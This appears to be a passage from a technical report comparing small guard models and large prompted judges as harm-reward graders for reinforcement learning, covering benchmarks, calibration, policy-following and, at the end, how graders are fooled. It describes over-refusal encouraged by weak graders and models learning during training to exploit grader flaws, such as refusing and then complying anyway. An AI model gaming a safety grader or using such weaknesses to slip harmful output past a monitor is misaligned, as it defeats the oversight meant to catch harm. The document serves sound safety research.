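Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3Guard in September, with versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It was trained on more than 1.19 million examples, many labeled by larger Qwen models. The variant that grades finished responses writes up to three lines. In Qwen's sample code, a request for bomb-making instructions produces "Safety: Unsafe" and "Categories: Violent". When the guard grades a response, it adds a line that records whether the model refused.

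With the refusal line, a training formula can penalise refusals without a second classifier, as the Qwen team's own combined reward did.

The safety line can also read "Controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context or the policy applied. A developer can count such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A reward could also give it a middle value, such as 0.5, to distinguish between responses that a two-way label would score the same.

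Very few training examples originally had the "controversial" label, so the team had to construct it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes splitting the data in half and training two models on one half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one model strict and the other permissive. Both models then labelled the other half, and the examples they disagreed on became "controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves reversed. The report calls the three labels severity levels, but this procedure finds cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which may or may not be moderately harmful. A reward of 0.5 for "controversial" would therefore reflect disagreement between reasonable policies more than half the harm of an unsafe response.

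A developer who uses a guard model also adopts its categories. Qwen3Guard's categories include copyright violations, politically sensitive topics (defined as deliberate falsehoods about governments, events or public figures) and a broad class of "unethical acts" that covers insults and stereotypes. None of these was a separate area among the four in OpenAI's rule-based work.

### The guards of 2026

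Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B are now two years old. Meta released Llama Guard 4, the successor to Llama Guard 3, in April 2025. It has 12 billion parameters, according to the title of NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), so it is no longer a small guard.

Several of the newer small models let the developer write the rule. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard that the French company Mistral AI released in August. Its input has separate fields for the context and level of strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as with ShieldGemma.

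The difference comes mainly from the training data, which has about 54 million examples. Many of them pair a harmful text with two questions, one about a harm it contains and one about a related harm it doesn't. For instance, the model should answer "no" when asked about physical violence in a description of a kidnapping. A model that had only learned to spot alarming text would fail on such pairs. Answering only the question asked also creates a risk for a harm reward, because a dangerous response can score as safe if the developer asks the wrong question.

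Other current guards include:

- PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi. According to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, it reads a written policy and scores several categories in one pass, which avoids ShieldGemma's repeated calls.
- Nemotron 3.5 Safety, a 4-billion-parameter model that also accepts a written policy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) dates its predecessor to March.
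- New Granite Guardian models, which IBM released with its Granite 4.1 family. *GraniteGuardian*, a documentation page from mozilla.ai, describes custom criteria and an optional mode in which a Granite Guardian model reasons before its verdict, at the price of longer delays.
- YuFeng-XGuard, a family of reasoning guards from Alibaba that *TRACE* (2026) describes as accepting either built-in or user-defined categories.
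- HaloGuard 2.0, from November, which has 0.8 billion parameters and about the same average F1 for precision and recall as Qwen3Guard's 4B and 8B versions on six English benchmarks.

HaloGuard 2.0 keeps a fixed set of categories but adds a probability of harm after every token, so an application can cut off a response partway through. Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version. A harm reward doesn't need to interrupt responses because it scores them after they are finished.

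### One response, from template to reward

In the earlier example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi. If the trained model replies with working instructions, a program inserts the request and the response into Llama Guard 3 1B's template, below the 13 categories. The guard processes the whole text once and assigns a probability to each possible next token, such as 0.92 to "unsafe" and 0.08 to "safe" (these numbers are invented). It outputs "unsafe", then "S2", the code for non-violent crimes.

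The simplest harm reward would give this response 0. A reward equal to the probability of "safe" would give it 0.08 and might give a refusal 0.99. The category code affects the reward only if the developer writes a formula that uses it.

To be a good reward, the probability should be accurate as well as high or low for the right responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and another guard, WildGuard, classified examples well but did worse on two measures of how reliable their probabilities were. If a guard gives almost every response a probability close to 0 or 1, those probabilities add little to its labels.

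The score must also depend on the response. Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, a guard that in effect judges only the prompt would provide almost no useful signal. Lenin and colleagues found this fault in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. They tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could usually predict the label from the prompt alone. The researchers consider this shortcut specific to streaming guards, which have to decide early, but a developer could run the same test on any guard before using it as a reward.

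### What the verdict leaves out

The guard would give the same label, "safe", to a curt refusal of the wifi request, a lecture on theft and an offer to help the user set up their own connection. It has no category for unhelpful or rude responses, whereas OpenAI's propositions also cover tone. Qwen3Guard's refusal label would distinguish a refusal from an answer, but not a kind refusal from a scolding one. A reward that uses a guard therefore needs another component, such as a helpfulness model, to score helpfulness and tone.

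A guard's probability reflects how likely it considers a violation, however minor, but is easily mistaken for a measure of severity. A guard might give a 99% probability that a crude insult is harassment and an 80% probability that a long answer about explosives is dangerous. The reward would then penalise the insult more, and a tail-risk objective could include the insult in the tail but leave out the explosives answer. It could help a little if the developer used category codes to penalise explosives more than insults, but a vague hint about explosives and a complete recipe would still get the same code.

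## Which kind of grader is more accurate on labelled tests?

On published tests, the best small guard models recognise harm about as reliably as large prompted judges, which they must do to be useful as harm rewards. Their training data and how well their rules match the test's rules seem to affect their accuracy more than their size does. The evidence is incomplete because most tests that include large judges used user prompts rather than the responses a harm reward would score, and the large judges tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

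F1 in this section always combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Scores on user prompts

Two public test sets allow a rough comparison. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 user queries to an open-source chatbot, each labelled as toxic or not. OpenAI released the other set, 1,680 texts covering eight harm categories, with a 2022 paper on moderation. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers large reasoning models and the policy-reading safeguard models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers guard models, and *ShieldGemma* adds the 2B version of Google's guard model.

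| Grader | Who reported it | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on the 2022 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safeguard training | OpenAI | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | Qwen team | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, loose mode | Qwen team | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | Qwen team | 72.9 | 80.5 |
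| ShieldGemma-2B | Google | 70.4 | 81.2 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Qwen team | 53.8 | 79.5 |

The best guards and gpt-5-thinking score nearly the same on both sets. Even the 0.6B guard is only about 2 to 3 points behind gpt-5-thinking. Training for the task raised gpt-oss-20b's score by about 4 points on each set. The 120B safeguard model scored 79.3 on ToxicChat and 82.9 on the 2022 set, no higher than the 20B one.

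### Why the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable

The developers' graders applied different rules. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on some of its internal policies. For the 2022 set, it used its current internal policies and adapted one to account for later changes. Qwen3Guard applied the categories it learned in training. Google gave ShieldGemma the 2022 set's original definitions. It presented each text as a chatbot response to an empty prompt, because the texts come from a web crawl and resemble neither prompts nor responses. When a grader's verdict differs from a label, the grader may have made a mistake or correctly applied a different rule.

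Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose mode, which differ only in how they count "controversial" content. On ToxicChat, the 8B guard scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, a set of prompts with stricter labels, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The treatment of borderline cases can therefore change the same model's score by about 15 points, far more than its 1.8-point lead over gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat.

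Other guards show the same pattern. WildGuard-7B scores 19 points higher than ShieldGemma-9B on Aegis but 10 points lower on the 2022 set.

Some of these scores also benefit from choices that a developer could make only by knowing the correct labels. Google reports the "optimal" F1, which uses whichever cut-off probability gives the best result. The Qwen team's figures for ShieldGemma-9B and 27B match Google's to the decimal, so the team probably copied them. Qwen's averages for its own guard use the better of its two modes on each test. This gives Qwen3Guard-8B an average of 90.0 on prompts, but either mode alone would average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival guard. During training, the developer doesn't have the correct labels and has to choose a mode or cut-off in advance.

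### Scores on model responses

The Qwen team also tested guards on seven English sets of responses, which are closer to what a harm reward has to judge:

| Guard | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 82.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 79.9 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 70.7 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 65.9 |

ShieldGemma-27B is 45 times the size of the smallest Qwen guard and scores 16 points lower. These figures come from the Qwen team, and the Qwen averages again use the better mode on each test. Choosing the better mode matters much less here, because the 0.6B guard would still average 81.6 in strict mode alone. A bigger concern is that the Qwen team built one of the seven test sets, using the reasoning and answers of reasoning models. Without that set, the 0.6B guard's lead over WildGuard shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.4, which still puts it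 level with a guard about 12 times its size.

The averages also hide large differences between test sets. LlamaGuard3-8B scores 89.8 on XSTest and 84.5 on HarmBench, close to the best guards, but only 45.2 on SafeRLHF. The low score is more likely due to SafeRLHF labelling many responses as harmful that Meta's rules allow than to a general weakness at recognising harm, which would probably have lowered all three scores.

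The developers' own tests of the two smallest well-known guards have the same problem. On Google's test set of responses, ShieldGemma-2B scores 74.3 and the 27B version 75.8, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4 and 65.6 for WildGuard. WildGuard scores 14 points higher than ShieldGemma-27B in the Qwen team's averages but 10 points lower on Google's set.

Fedorov and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 1B on an internal Meta dataset but didn't specify whether the guards judged prompts or responses. In English, it had an F1 of 89.9 and flagged 9.0% of safe examples. GPT-4 had an F1 of 80.5 and flagged 15.2%, but it was only prompted, with no training on Meta's categories.

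In all three developers' papers, the developer's own guard scores highest on the developer's own data. We should expect this if the labels follow the rules the guard learned. The result is still encouraging for a developer who plans to train a guard on labels made under the content policy, because the guard would have the same advantage during reinforcement learning. A developer who downloads a guard and hopes its rules are close enough to the policy would not get this advantage.

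### Does size matter once a guard has good training data?

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, provide something close to a controlled comparison. They trained a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters on WildGuard's training data, with extra labels from GPT-4.1 for the type of harm and the type of attack. It averaged 82.7 on four sets of responses, compared with 84.1 for Qwen3Guard-8B. WildGuard-7B averages 82.4 on the same four sets, going by the Qwen team's figures. With much the same training data, a model less than a twentieth of the size did equally well. (The small model also had a different design, so this isn't a pure test of size.)

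Within a family of guard models, larger versions usually do a little better. Qwen3Guard's score on responses rises 1.7 points from the 0.6B version to the 4B, but only 0.2 from the 4B to the 8B. Llama Guard 3 improves more with size. On Meta's English test, its 8B version has an F1 of 93.9 and flags 4.0% of safe examples, less than half the 1B version's rate.

Written reasoning doesn't necessarily make a small guard more accurate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a 2B guard that outputs only a label. It averaged 79.7 on text responses and beat two 3B guards that reason before giving a verdict, though the reasoning guards scored slightly higher on some of the smaller test sets.

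Size matters much more for general-purpose models not trained as graders. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests moderation across several media, including text, and combines safety, usefulness and reliability in one score. A general model with 3 billion parameters scored 32.3, while MiMo-V2.5, with 311 billion, had the highest score, 91.9. The best specialised guard, with 7 billion, scored 86.0. On safety alone, that guard scored 67.1, against 87.2 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

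Labels may substitute for model size. A large general model already encodes much of what people consider harmful, while a small one has to be trained on examples. This fits OpenAI's observation that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its policy-reading models. OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks when accuracy justifies the effort, but publishes no scores for these classifiers.

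However, the labels used to train small guard models often come from large models. The Qwen team labelled Qwen3Guard's training data by combining the votes of several large models, including one with 235 billion parameters. The combined labels had an F1 above 90 on a small set labelled by people. The team then used a 32-billion-parameter model to correct errors in the data. So when Qwen3Guard-0.6B matches a large judge, this is partly because it was trained on labels from large models.

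### Tests with newer models

Published comparisons test much older models than those a developer could use today. *ConsisGuard*, a guard-model paper from May 2026, still uses GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 among its large baselines. None of the 2026 tests in this report compares late-2026 frontier models with guard models on labelled responses, though two studies make part of that comparison.

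*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models and four guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. The items, half of them harmful, include prompts, prompt-response pairs, dialogues, statements about social groups and descriptions of actions. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, a small reasoning model, was right 85.6% of the time, flagging 9.7% of harmless items and missing 19.4% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, was right slightly more often. It flagged more of the harmless items (18.6%) but missed fewer of the harmful ones (8.7%).

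Error rates varied widely among the small general models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, so as a grader it would penalize almost everything. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items, so it would reward most harm. The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more of the harm that fell outside their documented categories.

The same study also provides the closest evidence on frontier judges. To check the labels, Hu had gpt-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 of the items from scratch, using the labelling policy. Their Cohen's kappa with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, which on a balanced set means agreement on roughly 94% of items. This is well above gpt-5.4-mini's 85.6% and suggests that a frontier judge with the right policy could beat every grader in the main test. But 150 items is a small sample, the main test used a different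 prompt, and the smaller test included no guard models.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on difficult examples such as safe requests that closely resemble unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%, averaged 67.2% on multilingual prompts, 72.6% on the responses, and 78.2% on SORRY-Bench, a set of responses to unsafe requests.

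No judge was reliably best. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst on the multilingual set but the best on a set of English prompts about recent slang and events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. Judges with more general knowledge tended to do better, though there were many exceptions. Skill at following instructions did not predict judging ability. A developer therefore has to test a candidate judge on the kind of response it will grade.

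A commercial judge can also fail to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no usable verdict on more than 10% of the SORRY-Bench examples because of safety filtering. In a training run, the missing scores would mostly be for the harmful responses that are most important to identify.

### What errors do to a tail-risk objective

Public tests usually contain many harmful examples, but a model that is already fairly safe produces few. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 538 risky queries in Chinese to four large models. Depending on the model, 0.9–3.4% of the responses were unsafe, rising to 12–30% when the researchers disguised the queries.

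Suppose, then, that a trained model writes 10,000 responses and 100 of them are harmful. Training aims at the worst 1%, which is also 100 responses. Ideally these would be the same 100. Two graders come up with the following:

| | 70% recall, 3% false positives | 90% recall, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 297 | 99 |
| Total flagged | 367 | 189 |
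| Share of flags that are harmful | 19% | 48% |
| Harmful responses missed | 30 | 10 |

If the graders only output "safe" or "unsafe", every flagged response ties for last place. A worst 1% drawn at random from the first grader's flags would contain about 19 harmful responses and 81 harmless ones. Most of the training pressure would then push the model to avoid acceptable answers, probably on sensitive subjects, where graders tend to flag answers by mistake. With the second grader, the draw would contain about 48 harmful responses and 52 harmless ones, which is far better but still misdirects more than half the pressure.

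Cutting the first grader's false positive rate to 1% would increase the harmful share of its flags from 19% to 41%, while raising its recall to 90% would increase the share only to 23%. Recall still matters, because harmful responses that the grader misses never enter the tail.

An ordinary F1 score barely shows this. On a test where half the responses are harmful, the first grader would have an F1 of 81 and the second 94, both respectable scores. On the 10,000 responses here, their F1 scores are 30 and 62.

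Real guards may do worse than either. If Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 9.0% of harmless responses, as it did on Meta's English test, it would raise 891 false alarms. Even if it caught all 100 harmful responses, only 10% of its flags would be right. The 8B version flagged 4.0% of harmless responses on that test, which would make 20% of its flags right. Ordinary responses may be easier to judge than Meta's test examples, which would reduce the false alarms, but most flags would be right only if there were fewer than 100 of them.

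The problem also gets worse as training succeeds. If 20% of the responses were harmful, as might happen with disguised requests early in a run, 85% of the first grader's flags would be correct. As the model improves, harmful responses become rarer but false alarms continue, so harmless responses make up more of the tail.

A grader that outputs probabilities can do better, because it can rank the responses it flags instead of giving them all the same score. If the first grader gave all 70 harmful responses it caught worse scores than its false alarms, the 100 worst-scored responses would include 70 harmful ones instead of 19. How close a real grader comes to that depends on how reliably it scores harmful responses worse than false alarms.

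### Does a grader's confidence match its accuracy?

A grader is well calibrated if its verdicts are right as often as its confidence implies, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

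Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in group $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share that are right and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. A guard that gives 100 verdicts, each with 95% confidence, and gets 75 right has an ECE of 20 points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models. When the models classified responses, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.4 points for MD-Judge to 28.0 for a classifier from the HarmBench project, with WildGuard at 18.8 and LlamaGuard3-8B at 24.0. The researchers consider anything over 10 poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence, whether or not they were right, so their scores do little to separate real harm from false alarms in the tail.

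The guards' reliability also depended on which model wrote the response. On responses to jailbreak prompts, LlamaGuard3-8B had an F1 of 60.0 for those written by Llama 2 and 91.2 for those by Starling, another open model. Some of these groups of responses were small, but a model's writing changes during reinforcement learning, so a guard that is accurate at the start of a run may not be at the end.

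All six open general models that Hu prompted were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 13 and 37 points, and the dedicated guards were better calibrated. Better calibration does not guarantee accuracy, though. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking but missed more than half of the harmful items.

The standard repair, temperature scaling, shrinks a grader's confidence by a fixed factor fitted on labelled examples. Hu fitted it on half of the test items and measured the result on the other half, where it reduced the general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and applied it to others, which is closer to what a developer without fresh labels would do. LlamaGuard3-8B's calibration error on responses fell only from 24.0 to 22.0, and MD-Judge's rose. Even when scaling makes a reward of 0.5 match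 the actual probability, it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a harmless response that scored worse than a harmful one will still score worse.

Some large judges don't provide a probability. OpenAI's interface for gpt-5.4-mini hides the probabilities of its answers, so Hu could only ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. In the open models, such ratings were better calibrated than the answer probabilities, but they allow only ten levels. A rule-based reward that relies on the probability of "yes" would need to get that probability from another source.

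Guard models can be poorly calibrated because they partly grade the request as well as the response, which is a particular problem for a harm reward. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single blank space, which can't be harmful, and asked Llama Guard models to judge them. LlamaGuard3-8B gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. A method such as GRPO cancels some of this bias because it compares responses to the same prompt. A tail-risk objective that ranks responses across prompts does not, so a harmless reply to a harmful request can end up in the worst 1% because of what the user asked.

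## Can a small model apply detailed rules?

A small model can apply detailed rules if its developer has trained it to do so, but it still tends to do worse than a large one when the rules are unfamiliar. Without such training, size matters a great deal. OpenAI tested this directly in 2024 as part of its work on rule-based rewards.

### Four sizes of grader

Mu and colleagues ran their grading prompts on four models. The table below labels the three smaller models by their training compute as a share of the largest model's. The researchers checked each grader's answers on the 21 propositions against human labels. They also built a reward from each grader's answers and counted how often that reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

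| | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on propositions | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Ranking errors, hard refusals | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ranking errors, soft refusals | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Ranking errors, allowed requests | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

The rewards did much better than the graders' accuracy would suggest. The smallest grader was wrong more often than right, yet its reward made few mistakes on hard refusals. One likely reason is that the reward uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, a grader might give "contains disallowed content" a probability of 0.6 for a polite refusal and 0.8 for working malware. It is wrong about the refusal, but it still scores the malware higher. The fitted weights can also correct for a grader that is consistently wrong by counting its "yes" as a "no".

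Allowed requests were the hardest for every grader. An ideal hard refusal is short and formulaic, so it looks nothing like malicious code, but a good answer to a borderline request can closely resemble a harmful answer. For example, a response that correctly classifies a hateful sentence may repeat it.

Mu and colleagues then trained models with graders of different sizes, keeping the helpfulness model and the size of the trained model fixed. As the grader grew, safety stayed roughly constant and over-refusal fell. The style of hard refusals was good with small graders, worse with medium-sized ones and good again with the largest. They suggest that the reward from a small grader mostly encourages refusal, which would explain the good style, since the model gets plenty of practice at refusing.

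In this experiment, the large grader was useful mainly for recognising when the model should help. Even the largest grader was least accurate, at 82.9%, when judging whether a response "fully complies" with the request.

The constant safety is weaker evidence that a small grader can recognise harm, because a model that refuses too often will be safe even if its grader is poor at recognising harm. Every run also started from a model that had already been trained on ideal responses written by a model of the largest size, and that training alone made it moderately safer.

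### Were the small graders reading the responses?

The results for individual propositions suggest that the two smallest graders often each gave one fixed answer to a proposition, whatever the response said. On "disallowed content", the smallest scored 7.4% and the next smallest scored 92.5%, which add up to 99.9%. We would see this if about 7.4% of the labelled responses contained disallowed content, the smallest grader always answered yes and the other always answered no. The two graders' scores add up to between 97% and 102% on 14 of the 21 propositions. This is an interpretation of the published figures that Mu and colleagues don't make themselves.

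If it is right, a grader that never flags anything would score 92.5%. The 0.5% grader scored 92.9%, so it may have been little better than that at finding disallowed content. The largest grader scored 96.9%, which is a real improvement but removes only a little over half of the errors made by never flagging anything.

The idea that small graders give a constant answer doesn't fit every proposition. On whether a response states an inability to comply, the smallest grader scored 5.6% and the second-smallest scored 94.4%. Almost half of the labelled responses are to requests that call for a refusal, so a constant answer is unlikely to be right 94% of the time. The second-smallest grader may have recognised refusals, and the smallest may have reversed the answers.

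The 0.5% grader scored 29.1% on that proposition. On whether a refusal contains additional content, it scored 10.1%, while the smallest grader scored 91.7%. These erratic results suggest that the prompts were part of the problem. The researchers had presumably tuned them for the largest grader, which they used in their main experiments. Prompts written for a smaller model might have worked better.

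The two largest graders in the test also differ 200-fold in training compute, so we can't tell from it how large a grader that hasn't been trained for the task has to be. Newer open models show a similar divide, though. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests whether models can detect policy violations. General models with 3–8 billion parameters were right 61–69% of the time, and those with about 70 billion were right more than 88% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter guard trained for the task was competitive with the large models.

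### Training in place of size

OpenAI's later work also suggests that training can make up for a model's small size. In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them.

| Model | Exact matches before safeguard training | Exact matches after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 43.6% |
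| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 46.3% |

For comparison, gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2% and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The 120B model, six times the size of the 20B one, scored 0.4 points higher without the safeguard training and 2.7 points higher with it. The training added 11.5 points to the 20B model's score and 13.8 to the 120B model's. OpenAI called it "especially surprising" that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking.

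The scores look low partly because exact agreement is a strict standard. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were five and errors on them were independent, a model that was right about each policy 85% of the time would match all five only 44% of the time. The test may also have favored the safeguard models, because OpenAI both trained them and set the test. On the two public test sets in the previous section, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beat gpt-5-thinking on one and narrowly lost on the other.

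### Training on many sets of rules

Several research groups have varied the rules from one training example to the next, so that a guard has to read them.

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained two guards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 167 policies from 19 classification schemes. Each prompt listed a selection of policies, and the guard earned a reward for the right verdict and for naming the right category. On test sets that used familiar schemes, both guards gave the right verdict about 86% of the time and named the right category about 78% of the time, compared with 84.8% and 75.4% for GPT-5. Llama Guard 3 8B named the right category only 1.8% of the time, because it kept answering in its own fixed format.

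Li and colleagues' results are partly due to the model they started with. Before their training, Qwen3-8B already named the right category 72.1% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. On datasets with unfamiliar policies, the training raised Qwen3-8B's category accuracy only from 76.5% to 79.9%. Small general models have improved, so OpenAI's 2024 results probably understate what an untrained small grader can do now.

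Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to supply rewards. It reads a set of rules, which they call a safety configuration, and scores a response without writing out any reasoning. They made its training data by keeping real conversations and changing the rules around them:

- A language model invented a new rule that would make a particular response unsafe, or one under which it would be safe.
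- Other examples paired a strict and a lenient version of the same rule. A lenient rule on violence might ban only the most graphic injuries, while a strict one also bans milder scenes. The model had to learn that the same response deserves a lower score under the strict version.

The second kind of example is especially useful for a harm reward because it teaches the model about degrees of harm without anyone labeling severity by hand.

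Jiang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter reward model on CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with unusual policies, such as one for a game developer that allows blood but not severed limbs. The model's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 94.6. Llama-3.1-70B scored 82.7 even with written reasoning, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 85.9. A 2-billion-parameter version of the model scored 89.0. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model without the invented rules, its score fell to 81.5, so most of its advantage came from the training data.

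The model can flag harmful content even without the relevant rule. With the rule in place, it flagged 84% of a set of harmful responses. When the researchers deleted the rule, it still flagged about 72%. When they replaced the rule with explicit permission, it flagged about 14%. A developer who wants to allow a type of content therefore has to permit it explicitly, because leaving it off the list of banned content has little effect.

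Jiang and colleagues also used their configurable reward model as the reward in online training, and compared it with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B that received the same rules. Under a policy for a language-learning service, training with the untrained judge produced a model that scored 0.93 for safety and 3.0 for helpfulness, while training with the configurable reward model produced one that scored 0.83 and 4.7. As with OpenAI's larger graders, the better grader produced a more helpful model, though here the model scored lower on safety.

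### Does a steady verdict mean that the judge reads the rules?

Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, trained a 12-billion-parameter judge to handle differently worded rubrics (lists of grading criteria). GPT-4.1 wrote a separate rubric for each of about 27,000 labelled examples. Simply mixing these examples with ones that used a fixed rubric made the judge less consistent, probably because some of the generated rubrics were poor. The judge did better when training began with the fixed rubric alone and gradually added the generated ones.

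They then graded the same 520 responses, all on financial topics, under three rubrics:

| Judge | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Their 12B judge | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, the model they started from | 85.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.6% | 84.2% |

The 12B judge is impressively accurate for its size, though the main results come from a single training run. Its consistency is harder to interpret because the correct labels were the same under all three rubrics, so a judge that ignored the rubric would have been perfectly consistent. The test shows that the judge can handle reworded rubrics. Testing whether it follows them would also require rubrics that change the correct label, as the policies in Jiang and colleagues' tests do.

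### Unfamiliar rules

A trained guard's lead over a large model can disappear on a different set of rules. *AdaGuard* reports results on two sets of user-defined policies, one from the same project as the guards' training data and the other, DynaBench, from the earlier DynaGuard work.

| Grader | Accuracy on AdaGuard's own test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
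| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

On its own project's test, the 8B guard scores 13 points higher than GPT-5.2, but on DynaBench it scores 6 points lower. The 0.6B guard also does well on the project's test but is close to chance on DynaBench. The 4B and 8B guards score almost the same on the project's test, so size seems to matter more when the rules are unfamiliar. DynaBench isn't purely a safety test, because many of its rules cover matters such as whether a chatbot may use emojis.

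### One rule at a time

Long policies are also difficult because their rules can interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 conversations and three levels of policy. A first-level policy has about 16 independent rules. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

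Graders had to list every rule that a conversation broke. Some read the whole policy at once, and others judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already gathered for them. Each score below is an average over four levels of strictness, which range from requiring an exact match to allowing errors of up to 30% of the number of rules broken.

| Grader | Whole policy | One rule at a time |
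|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.2% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 23.6% | 52.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 22.5% | 44.5% |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 27.6% |
| DynaGuard-8B | Not tested | 6.5% |

Splitting up the policy almost doubled the 20B model's score but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Nearly all of the 20B model's gain came from policies whose rules interact through exceptions and conditions, where its score rose from 8.8% to 53.4%. With independent rules, it rose only from 55.7% to 58.3%, so the model's main weakness was working out how rules fit together. The 8B guards did poorly even with single rules, although both accept user-written policies.

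These figures depend heavily on other language models, which wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct answers by majority vote. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked. The scores also exclude cases that a model refused to grade. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases when it read the whole policy.

For a harm reward, the results support OpenAI's decision to ask about one proposition at a time, and suggest that a trained model of about 20 billion parameters could answer many of those questions. But Zhang and colleagues had already worked out which exceptions applied before giving the grader the rule. A developer would have to write the exceptions into each proposition, or use a larger model to work out which ones apply.

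## How easily is each kind of grader fooled?

Guard models and prompted judges can both be fooled, and the differences within each group are larger than any consistent difference between the groups. Researchers test this on fixed text by making superficial changes to a response and checking whether the verdict changes. They also test it in training by using a grader as the reward and examining what the model learns to write. Training is the harder test because it favours any response that the grader scores too highly, so a flaw that affects few ordinary responses can end up affecting most of what the trained model writes.

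### Refusals that hide harmful content

Many guard models fail to label a response unsafe when it refuses a harmful request but then fulfils it anyway. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a likely cause in the guards' training data. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard-7B, are labelled "harmless". In GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

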